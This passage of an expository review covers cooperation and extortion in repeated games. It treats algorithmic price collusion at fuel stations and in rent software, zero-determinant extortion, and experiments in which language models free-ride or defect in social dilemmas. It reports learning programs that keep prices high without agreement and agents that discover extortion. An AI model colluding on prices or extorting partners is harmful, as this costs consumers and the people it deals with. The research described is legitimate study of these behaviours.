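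Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a summary with the same title. The team looked for sudden changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its prices each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. If at least two of these changed within four weeks, the team counted the station as having adopted the software. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

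Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't in ways that explain their profits. For example, a station with rising profits might be more willing to invest. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a measure of how strongly headquarters encouraged it. They estimated that adoption caused by this encouragement raised margins by about 15%. The method works only if headquarters did nothing else at the same time that affected margins, which is hard to verify.

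After stations adopted the software, margins rose only at those with local competitors. If the software had merely predicted demand better, it should have raised margins at stations without competitors too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. After adoption, stations in these markets were more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to respond to a price increase.

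This pattern resembles the punishment in the simulations and is hard to explain if the software only made each station more efficient. But the data don't show which programs the stations used or whether competitors bought the same one. If they did, the supplier's software might have used information from all of them to coordinate their prices, without any program needing to learn to punish. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence that any of the firms behaved anticompetitively.

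### A cartel without an agreement

When sellers keep prices high together, their customers pay more. This still counts as cooperation under West and colleagues' definition, which requires a benefit to another individual but not to everybody. Each seller's high price benefits its rival, and is profitable partly because the rival keeps its own price high in return. More effective cooperation can therefore leave people outside the group worse off, even if every seller gains.

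Competition law is meant to prevent this kind of cooperation, but those who enforce it usually look for an agreement. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities have focused on explicit communication between competitors because it is hard to be certain that high prices result from collusion. People can also coordinate without leaving a record of the rule they follow. Existing law applies if two firms agree to fix prices and use software to do it, but if each firm buys a pricing program independently and the programs learn to keep prices high, there may be no communication to find. Clark and Ershov judged that, as of June 2023, adopting such software independently would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions.

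The difficulty resembles the difference between Hobbes and Hume. The law requires something like a covenant, but the programs have at most a convention, without even the sense of common interest that Hume attributed to his rowers. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) simulates markets with a more advanced form of reinforcement learning and examines whether this mismatch leaves a gap in the cartel prohibition and whether the law should expand to cover it.

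An agreement is easier to look for when competitors use the same supplier. Clark and Ershov report more than twenty lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software helps American landlords set rents. The plaintiffs claimed that the software allowed property owners to coordinate on higher prices. In such a case, lawyers can argue that the supplier acted as the hub of a conspiracy, passing information between firms that never spoke to one another. They can't make that argument if competing firms use separate programs that have access only to public prices.

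Some economists have therefore proposed that authorities examine the pricing rule instead of the communication. An authority could test a program before a firm used it by simulating a competitor's price cut and watching the response, as Calvano and colleagues did. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested two other changes if the evidence of collusion grew stronger. Firms that had broken competition law might have to prove that their algorithms did not contribute, and the law might also cover the outside experts who supply the algorithms.

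The code of a program that learns only partly specifies its pricing rules, which limits how far it supports Clark and Ershov's view that such rules should be easier to examine in software than in people. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the code contained a method for updating estimates, and the punishment appeared later, in a table of 3,375 numbers that differed between runs. Testing the software before it went on sale would have revealed no punishment, because the programs were still choosing prices at random. A later test would need careful interpretation, since sellers in a competitive market also cut their prices when a rival does. The clearest signs of punishment in the simulations were that both sellers cut their prices further after a small forced cut and then returned to the old high price.

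## Theory and experiments on players who reason

The pricing programs had to go through price wars before their estimates reflected them, but a player who reasons can work out a partner's response before either has acted. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this foresight can prevent cooperation from starting.

### A known last round

Suppose the two academics who exchange houses know that they will do so exactly ten times. No exchange follows the tenth, so each does better by defecting in it. In the ninth, each can see that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so cooperating would gain nothing later and each defects then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth exchange and every earlier one. They defect from the start and earn 20 each over the ten rounds, although they would have earned 30 each by cooperating throughout.

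Game theorists call this argument backward induction. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when players know the number of rounds, but that cooperation becomes feasible when they cannot predict it, as in the earlier calculation with Tit for Tat.

The argument requires the players to know about each other's rationality, as well as to be rational themselves. In the tenth round, a player defects simply because she is rational. To defect in the ninth, she must also know that her partner is rational, because an irrational partner might reward her in the tenth for having cooperated. To defect in the eighth, she must know that he knows that she is rational, and each earlier round requires another layer of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, standard treatments assume all these layers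 by making rationality common knowledge. Common knowledge, which Lewis thought conventions need, here leads both players to defect in every round.

A little doubt about whether a partner is selfish can restore cooperation. Suppose a player thinks that her partner plays Tit for Tat with probability *q* and otherwise always defects. She could play Tit for Tat herself for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Against a Tit for Tat player this earns 31, compared with 22 for defecting throughout. Against an unconditional defector it earns 19 instead of 20. The plan is therefore better than defecting throughout if *q* is above 1/10. In a game of *n* rounds the threshold is 1/*n*, so with a hundred rounds a probability just over 1% is enough. A selfish partner who knows about her doubt then has a reason to behave like a Tit for Tat player for most of the game.

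Real people may not follow the argument even when someone has explained the game to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes informal experiments by Howard Raiffa, an early game theorist, in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as backward induction predicts. He apparently mentioned the finding in a 1951 report to the US Office of Naval Research, but later versions seem to have left it out.

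Selection can also undo cooperation in a game of known length, but it might take many generations, while two players who reason give up cooperation before their first move. In a population of Tit for Tat players who always play ten rounds, a mutant that defects only in the tenth earns 1 more than the others and spreads. Once everyone does this, a mutant that also defects in the ninth earns 1 more, and so on. Looking ahead too little can be just as harmful. In *SODE* (2026), a reasoning model defected in a repeated game because it compared the payoffs of one round and ignored how its choice might affect later ones.

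### Extorting a partner who learns

Even when the game has no known end, a player may use foresight against her partner. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can impose a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other does.

The exchange of houses provides a simple case. Suppose one academic adopts the following rule. If her partner looked after her house last time, she looks after his with probability 5/7. If he left hers in a mess, she does the same to his. Let *y* be the fraction of exchanges in which he cooperates. In the long run, she cooperates in a fraction 5*y*/7. As before, each starts with 2, gains 2 when the other cooperates and pays 1 for cooperating. Their average payoffs are therefore:

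- hers: 2 + 2*y* − 5*y*/7 = 2 + 9*y*/7
- his: 2 + 2(5*y*/7) − *y* = 2 + 3*y*/7

Her gain over mutual defection is always three times his. He can choose how much they both gain by changing *y*, but he can't change the ratio. Press and Dyson write the relation as:

*s*₁ − *P* = *χ*(*s*₂ − *P*)

Here *s*₁ is the extortioner's average payoff, *s*₂ is her partner's, *P* is the payoff for mutual defection and *χ* is the extortion factor, which is 3 in this case. The equation is a special case of the more general linear relation *αs*₁ + *βs*₂ + *γ* = 0. They call strategies that impose such a relation zero-determinant strategies, because they found them by choosing probabilities that make a certain determinant zero.

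*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a formula for rules like this one, which respond only to the partner's last move. For house-sitters whose partner always cooperates, the formula gives the following results.

| Extortion factor | Chance that she cooperates after he does | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
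| 2 | 80% | 3.20 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 71% | 3.29 | 2.43 |
| 10 | 57% | 3.43 | 2.14 |

With a factor of 1, the rule is Tit for Tat, apart from the first move. Higher factors give the extortioner more, but they leave her partner with less reason to cooperate, since he can always get 2 by defecting. Press and Dyson's example uses the more common payoffs of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. With these payoffs and a factor of 3, the extortioner can get at most about 3.73 and her partner about 1.91.

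Extortion works on a partner who adjusts his behaviour to raise his own payoff. Each time the house-sitter's partner cooperates a little more often, he earns a little more, so he ends up cooperating all the time. Press and Dyson simulated this with a factor of 5 and ten different ways of adjusting. In every run the partner reached his maximum of 1.59, which gave the extortioner 3.94, but they did not prove that this always happens. A longer memory would not have helped the partner, because they proved that against a player who remembers only the last round, any long-memory strategy has the same effect as some short-memory strategy.

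Press and Dyson call such a partner an "evolutionary" player. He may be extremely good at raising his own score, but he doesn't consider that the other player has a strategy and could change it. A partner who does consider this has a theory of mind, and he can defect in protest, hoping that she will offer better terms. In the example with a factor of 3, this loses him 0.43 per exchange and deprives her of 1.29. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. But if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, she won't respond to his protest, and he loses by resisting.

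So understanding one's partner is not always enough to escape extortion, and an extortioner may gain by convincing her partner that she will never reconsider. Her rule is hardly more complicated than Tit for Tat, and she needs foresight only to choose it, not to follow it. Even choosing it may not require a reasoner. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes learning agents, trained by a method called M-FOS, that discovered zero-determinant extortion independently. Most learning programs treat a partner's behaviour as part of their surroundings, but agents in this line of research learn how their actions will affect what the partner learns.

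### When extortioners meet each other

An extortioner does well only if her partner doesn't also extort. If both house-sitters use the 5/7 rule, each cooperates 5/7 as often as the other, which is possible only if neither cooperates at all. In a single population, as a successful strategy becomes more common, its users meet each other more often. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cite several earlier studies that found that extortion therefore fails in all but very small populations.

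In one of those studies, Hilbe and colleagues simulated players that copied successful strategies. With the payoffs they used, extortioners had good prospects only in populations of up to about ten. In tiny populations, players can gain an advantage by outscoring their partners even when this lowers their own payoffs, which is also why spite can spread there.

A computer tournament run by Stewart and Plotkin shows that a strategy can often beat its opponents and still score poorly overall. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports that an extortioner with a factor of 2 outscored its opponent in more matches than any other strategy except Always Defect, but finished second to last in total points, ahead of only Always Defect. Tit for Tat never outscores its opponent over a long match, but it earns many points by cooperating with other cooperators.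 Shulman concludes that extortion "beats" Tit for Tat only if we change what counts as winning.

Stewart and Plotkin found that the opposite kind of zero-determinant strategy, which they call generous, does best in larger populations. Suppose a house-sitter always cooperates after her partner cooperates, and forgives one defection in five. If he defects in a fraction *d* of exchanges, her average payoff falls short of 3 by 1.2*d* and his by 0.6*d*. She loses twice as much as he does and never outscores him. But he would earn more by always cooperating, and two players who both use her strategy earn 3 each.

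In simulations of 100 players, populations that started with extortion evolved towards generosity. When mutants could use any strategy that depends on the last round, all but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. By Stewart and Plotkin's formula, which assumes weak selection, a generous house-sitter of this kind in a population of 100 can forgive just under one defection in five. If she forgives more, selection can favour a strategy that replaces hers.

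Extortion can still help cooperation start. Among unconditional defectors, an extortioner never cooperates and earns the same payoff as they do, so extortioners can become common by chance. Hilbe and colleagues found that a strategy called "win-stay, lose-shift" can then take over. Its players repeat their last action after a good payoff and change it after a bad one, so they cooperate whenever both players did the same thing in the previous round. In large populations, adding extortioners to a mixture of defectors and win-stay, lose-shift players made cooperation more common.

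Extortion can also last if the two players come from different populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the microbes that live in them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, the hosts came to extort them and obtained on average over 90% of the gains from cooperation. The microbes adapted to the hosts' strategy, which stayed nearly fixed because the hosts evolved too slowly to give up extortion for outright defection.

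Two extortioners who also learn can push each other towards cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that chose each move based on the earlier rounds of a 100-round game, so they could adapt to a partner during a game as well as learn from one game to the next. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which kind of partner it had. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

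Weis and colleagues then examined the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to identify each one and respond to it as profitably as possible. When they stopped its training and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating a little more, and both became more cooperative.

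Telling the agents which partner they were facing led to mutual defection. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the partner has less opportunity to influence it. Being open to extortion helped make cooperation possible. The result comes from one game with small networks, and it shows only that mutual extortion can lead to cooperation under this kind of training. In the simpler case of two house-sitters who never revise the 5/7 rule, mutual extortion leads to permanent defection.

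### Reasoners who choose alike

Suppose two players face a single Prisoner's Dilemma, reason in exactly the same way and know it. Each can infer that the other will reach the same conclusion, so either both will cooperate and earn 3, or both will defect and earn 2. It therefore seems that each should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". According to the Alignment Forum's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argued that if there is only one rational conclusion, two rational players should realise that they will both reach it.

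Sasidevan and Sinha (2018), in *Co-action provides rational basis for the evolutionary success of Pavlovian strategies*, develop the idea mathematically. They think the usual reasoning behind a Nash equilibrium is inconsistent when the players' situations are identical. It assumes that each player knows the others can analyse the game as well as she can, but it also has her consider changing her choice while theirs stay the same. They propose that each player should instead look for the strategy that would be best if everyone used it. If both house-sitters cooperate with probability *p*, each expects:

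3*p*² + (1 + 4)*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *p*)² = 2 + *p*

This is highest when *p* is 1, so both should cooperate.

Players who use the same strategy may still take different actions. If defecting against a cooperator earned 8, and the other payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, the best shared strategy would be to cooperate at random three times in four. Each player would then average 3.25. This is more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, because the 8 and 0 they earn when only one defects average 4.

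The standard objection is that her choice may be good evidence about his but cannot change it, so she would still earn 1 more by defecting. The same point separated Savage's formula from Jeffrey's. Philosophers discuss this case as a Dilemma between replicas, and the objection is part of causal decision theory, in which people should judge an action by what it would bring about. The players' similarity also doesn't establish which choice is rational. If defection is rational, two perfect reasoners will both defect, and they will be just as alike as two cooperators.

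A defender can answer that it is impossible for only one player to defect, so neither should count on it. The objector can accept that this will never happen and still deny that either player's choice controls the other's. The two sides agree about what will happen but disagree about which outcomes a player should compare when choosing, so the payoffs don't settle the dispute.

Few people are similar enough for the argument to apply fully. Suppose someone who accepts it thinks her partner is an exact double with probability *r*, and otherwise a stranger whose choice is unrelated to hers. In the house-sitters' game, she then expects to gain 2*r* − 1 more by cooperating than by defecting, so she should cooperate if *r* is above 1/2. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold by the same calculation.

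Copies of one program can be exact doubles. If they receive the same input and use no randomness, they must produce the same output. A designer who writes a program to play against its own copies can ignore the philosophical dispute, since her one decision determines both moves. Each copy earns 3 if the program cooperates and 2 if it defects, so under causal decision theory too, she should write the program that cooperates.

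The dispute returns if the program itself has to reason about what to do. Logical decision theory, which the Alignment Forum describes as a generalisation of Hofstadter's view, recommends deciding as if one were choosing the output of one's own decision procedure. Copies that reason this way treat each other's moves as results of the same choice, whereas copies that reason causally treat them as separate events and both defect. Even copies that follow logical decision theory may act differently from each other if they have different information or draw their own random numbers. They also have to know that they are dealing with copies, since an outsider could exploit a program that cooperates with everyone.

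Programs that can read each other's code can check what the other will do. For instance, a program could cooperate if its partner's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Its designer would gain nothing by changing it to defect, because the partner would detect the change and defect too. This meets the causal objection, since the contents of one program affect what the other does. But the arrangement is fragile, because an extra space in the code would end cooperation. The Alignment Forum reports that logical decision theorists have found ways for programs to cooperate without being identical, if they have common knowledge of each other's algorithms.

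Sasidevan and Sinha also apply their approach to repeated games. If both players took the same action in the last round, they see that they are in the same position and both cooperate. If they took different actions, they no longer regard themselves as alike, so they fall back on ordinary Nash reasoning and both defect. That makes them alike again, so they cooperate in the next round. This strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov. Reasoning can therefore lead to a strategy that also does well under selection. But the derivation assumes that players stop recognising their similarity after one mismatch. If the mismatch was only a mistake, two identical reasoners could realise this and go on cooperating.

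### Rational players with evolved preferences

So far the players have cared only about their own payoffs. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, let selection change what players care about instead of what they do. In their model, each player inherits a number *δ* between 0 and 1 and values an outcome at:

(1 − *δ*) × own payoff + *δ* × the other's payoff

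A player with a *δ* of 0 is selfish. All players know each other's *δ*, and each pair plays a Nash equilibrium of the game, based on how the two players value its outcomes. But the number of offspring depends on the real payoffs, so caring about others does not in itself produce more offspring.

Salahshour and Couzin set the payoffs at 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, and varied the reward for mutual cooperation. Suppose the reward is 4.5 and a player has a *δ* of 0.15. The game then looks like this to her:

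| As valued with *δ* = 0.15 | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Defect | 4.25 | 1 |

For her, the Prisoner's Dilemma has become a Stag Hunt, because she prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. A player whose *δ* is below 0.1 always defects, and one whose *δ* is above 0.2 always cooperates. Players between these values cooperate conditionally, although nobody has given them a rule such as Tit for Tat.

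Caring about others can raise a player's real payoff because it changes how partners behave. When a conditional cooperator meets a selfish player, both defect and earn 1. Two conditional cooperators with a *δ* of 0.15 have more than one equilibrium, and in the model they cooperate at random, in this case half the time. They average about 2.6, so a few of them can spread among selfish players. They recognise each other by their preferences, rather than by a signal as the mutants did in Robson's secret handshake.

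Cooperation keeps rising and falling, however. Conditional cooperators always cooperate with unconditional ones, who earn 4.5 from them and become more common. Defectors can then exploit the unconditional cooperators and multiply. Conditional cooperators defect against defectors, so they eventually do better again. Salahshour and Couzin found this cycle in simulations of 10,000 players who all started out selfish. Placing the players on a grid barely changed how much they cooperated.

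In these simulations, cooperation evolved only when the reward for mutual cooperation was above 4. With the usual reward of 3, defectors took over. In general, conditional cooperators can exist in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the two payoffs for matching actions add up to more than the two for different actions. The house-sitters' game just misses this condition, because 3 + 2 equals 4 + 1. The mechanism therefore works only in games where helping has a larger benefit, or requires a smaller sacrifice, when the partner also helps, so it is less general than the paper's title suggests.

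The assumption that everyone knows everyone else's *δ* is even more important. A selfish player who could pass for an altruist would receive cooperation and give none, like an impostor who sends the secret handshake in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Salahshour and Couzin acknowledge that the assumption is crucial and suggest that it may hold in small groups or where people have reputations, but leave uncertainty about other people's preferences to future work.

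In the model, rational choice explains why a conditional cooperator cooperates, given her preferences, and selection explains why she has those preferences. The model doesn't require her to deliberate. Salahshour and Couzin suggest that much simpler organisms could have some mechanism that alters how they respond to payoffs, in which case "rational" would mean only that they behave as if they were choosing an equilibrium.

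### People who refuse bad terms

People often behave like conditional cooperators, which makes them harder to extort than Press and Dyson's evolutionary player. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students did not know how long the game would last or whether their opponent was human. Half faced an extortionate program and half a generous one. Against either program, a student could expect to earn the most by always cooperating.

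The extortionate programs earned more than the students who played them, as the theory predicts. But those students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds, compared with 67.7% for students facing generous programs. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Cooperation with generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With extortionate programs it rose only from about 30% to 40%, an increase that could be due to chance.

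Withholding cooperation punished the program, whether or not the students intended this. A student who cooperated 10% less with the more extortionate program lost about 1.1 cents per round, but the program lost about 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that people gave up money to resist unfair treatment.

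Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The extortionate programs began by defecting and never cooperated after a round of mutual defection, so cooperation could start only if the student cooperated while the program defected. The generous programs began by cooperating and sometimes cooperated again after mutual defection. Students cooperated in 81.1% of rounds after their opponent had cooperated and in 22% after it had defected. Students who merely responded to the last move would have cooperated less with the extortionate programs even if they never noticed that the terms were unfair.

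Another experiment suggests that people give in to extortion when protest is pointless. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, an extortionate program earned more than a generous one when the game was long enough and people knew that they were playing a computer. Once they learned how the game worked, they cooperated about equally with both kinds of program, and more than half of the extortioners averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. Press and Dyson's theory would predict this, since protest cannot change the terms a fixed program offers. But the longer game also gave people more time to discover that cooperating raised their scores, so knowing about the computer may not have been the only reason they gave in.

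People also try to extort each other. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that players succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that incentives to compete can make extortion harder to stop. Hobbes blamed people's quarrels partly on their wish to compare themselves with others, and experimenters can create such a wish by paying players to compete.

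## Experiments with language models

A language model learns to predict text by training on a vast amount of human writing, including moral advice, game theory textbooks and descriptions of the games that experimenters ask it to play. Its developers then train it to give answers that people prefer. This makes its cooperation harder to interpret than the pricing programs' cooperation, because those programs learned only from their own profits. A language model that cooperates may be calculating which choice has the best payoff, imitating what people write, or following a fixed habit regardless of the payoffs. The experiments also seem to contradict each other, since models cooperate almost always in some and almost never in others.

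### Reasoning models that free-ride

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. With seven members, a copy gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes, but if all seven contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens instead of 20.

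The agents also chose between two groups at the start of each round. In one, members could use a second allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish each other, while the other had no sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The prompts contained the rules, past results and a request for the best strategy, but did not specify a goal.

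Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment that inspired this one. Three other models without special training in reasoning (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3) averaged between 13.7 and 14.9. None of the four ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer. Reasoning models, which their developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering, contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and gave 5 or fewer in 69% of its decisions, while o1-preview averaged 9.2 tokens and gave 5 or fewer in 51%.

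Not every reasoning model was a free rider, though. On its medium setting, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and never gave 5 tokens or fewer, but it mostly stuck to about half its allowance whatever happened. On its high setting it gave more on average, yet it earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. (The results for this setting and for o1-preview come from a single run each.)

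The cooperative models also enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas all the models rewarded more often than they punished. Llama-3.3-70B, which matched the human level of contributions, punished about once for every 17 rewards.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) makes a closer comparison by using pairs of models from the same developer, one with explicit reasoning and one without. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, two players start with 100 points each. Each can keep the points or give them to the other, who receives double. In its public goods game, four players can each keep 100 points or put them into a fund that is doubled and shared equally, so a contributor gets back 50 of the 100 points they put in. Each model played each game 100 times, one round at a time.

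| Model | Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96 | 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in all four pairs, but by very different amounts. It nearly eliminated cooperation in Gemini but hardly changed it in Claude. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without reasoning.

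Two models from the same developer may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason by changing only its instructions. When they asked it to write out fifteen intermediate steps before choosing, the share of trials in which it contributed to the public good fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. This is good evidence that the reasoning itself reduced cooperation, at least in GPT-4o. The paper's title refers to a similar, still disputed claim that people give more when they decide quickly.

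In one trial, GPT-4o's list of steps ended with ensuring its own self-interest, although the instructions had not told it to be selfish. Reasoning may therefore have not only helped the model calculate the consequences but also led it to treat the question as a game theory exercise in which players are supposed to maximise their own points. But writing down reasons does not always have this effect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked all their agents to explain their decisions before giving the number of tokens, and GPT-4o still contributed more than two-thirds of its allowance.

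Li and Shirado also mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four that played the public goods game for ten rounds. In groups with two of each, 57.5% of players contributed at first, but the share later fell below half. GPT-4o contributed less after meeting free riders, and o1 contributed somewhat more after meeting contributors. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Cheats in bacteria create the same conflict between an individual's success within its group and the success of the group as a whole.

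### Newer models that defect without reasoning

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models don't cooperate even when they answer immediately, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The games included a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.

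The fourth was the Traveler's Dilemma. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives the lower price minus $2. Both would like to get $5, but each can gain by naming a slightly lower price than the other, and repeating this reasoning leads to $2.

When the models played each game once, with no way to make agreements, all the newer ones chose the uncooperative action nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its points in about 80% of cases. Unlike the earlier experimenters, Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points.

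That instruction affects whether the game is a dilemma at all. Points in a prompt represent a model's preferences only if the model cares about nothing else. In Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma, giving away 100 points adds 200 to the partner's score. A player that values each of its partner's points more than half as much as one of its own would therefore cooperate by rational choice, much like the altruists in Salahshour and Couzin's model. GPT-4o's cooperation in that game could reflect concern for its partner, a guess about what the experimenter wanted, or no calculation at all. Telling a model to maximise its own points rules out the first explanation if the model follows the instruction.

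### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules so that even a selfish player could gain from cooperating. In one version, players could sign a contract that transferred points between them depending on what each did. Suppose the academics who exchange houses agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator will give the cooperator 2 points. A lone defector then ends up with 4 − 2 = 2 and the cooperator with 1 + 2 = 3. Each player now gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, whatever the other does.

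In another version, players could let a mediator choose for them. Suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for anyone who delegates alone. If a player's partner has delegated, she gets 3 by delegating too and at most 2 by acting for herself. If her partner has not delegated, the mediator defects for her, so she gets the same payoff as if she had defected herself. Delegating therefore never leaves her worse off than defecting.

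Each model proposed a contract or a plan for the mediator. The models then voted on the proposals, and each decided whether to accept the winner. Tewolde and colleagues also tested repeated games, where each round had an 80% chance of leading to another with the same partner, and games with changing partners whose records the players could see. The table gives average payoffs across all four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of running the replicator equation on the mixture of models.

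| Arrangement | Even mixture of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with their own records | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Changing partners, with their past partners' records too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without contracts, mediators or repetition, selection reduced cooperation because it eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With any of these arrangements, selection increased cooperation because the models that used them well earned the most. GPT-4o often failed to delegate to the mediator and sometimes chose at random even after working out which action was better.

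This is the best evidence so far that language models can cooperate because they benefit from it. The same models that defected in the plain games cooperated once the payoffs favoured it, which a fixed habit of cooperating or defecting would not explain. They most often explained their choices by their own gain and by how the other players would respond. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the contracts they proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did.

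But the experimenters enforced the contracts automatically, as Hobbes's sovereign would, so no model could sign one and then refuse to pay. The result therefore shows that models can find and accept a good bargain, but not that they would keep it without enforcement.

The results for reputation are harder to explain as calculation. A selfish player has more reason to protect its reputation when further rounds are likely, yet the models cooperated more when further rounds were less likely. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners with no record. Showing the models more of their partners' history reduced cooperation, perhaps because they handled the longer record badly. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each type of arrangement, although for reputation the strongest version of the proof needs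 the fuller records. The models mostly reached a cooperative outcome when the arrangement made the benefit of cooperating easy to see.

### Paying to prevent a disaster that cannot happen

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the reverse of CoopEval's results for plain games. In its game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster destroys all their savings with a probability the players know in advance. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round.

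Whether to pay depends on the risk. If the probability of disaster is 10%, members of a group that pays nothing keep an average of 36 units each, while members of a group that meets the target keep 20. If the probability is 90%, paying nothing leaves them an average of only 4. The two options are equally good at 50%. Even at high risk, paying makes sense only if the others pay too, so the game resembles a Stag Hunt more than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

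When the risk is zero, there is no disaster to prevent and the pool returns nothing, so a player who contributes loses units and helps nobody. Contributing would not count as cooperation under the definition that West, Griffin and Gardner use for animals. Yet four of the five models contributed, and three of them gave about an equal share of the target. Huynh and colleagues repeated the test with neutral wording, because the original prompt described the pool as a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. They then also told the player that it was in a paid experiment and that only its own final payoff mattered. The table shows how many of its 40 units the average player contributed when all six were copies of one model.

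| Model | Zero risk, original wording | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

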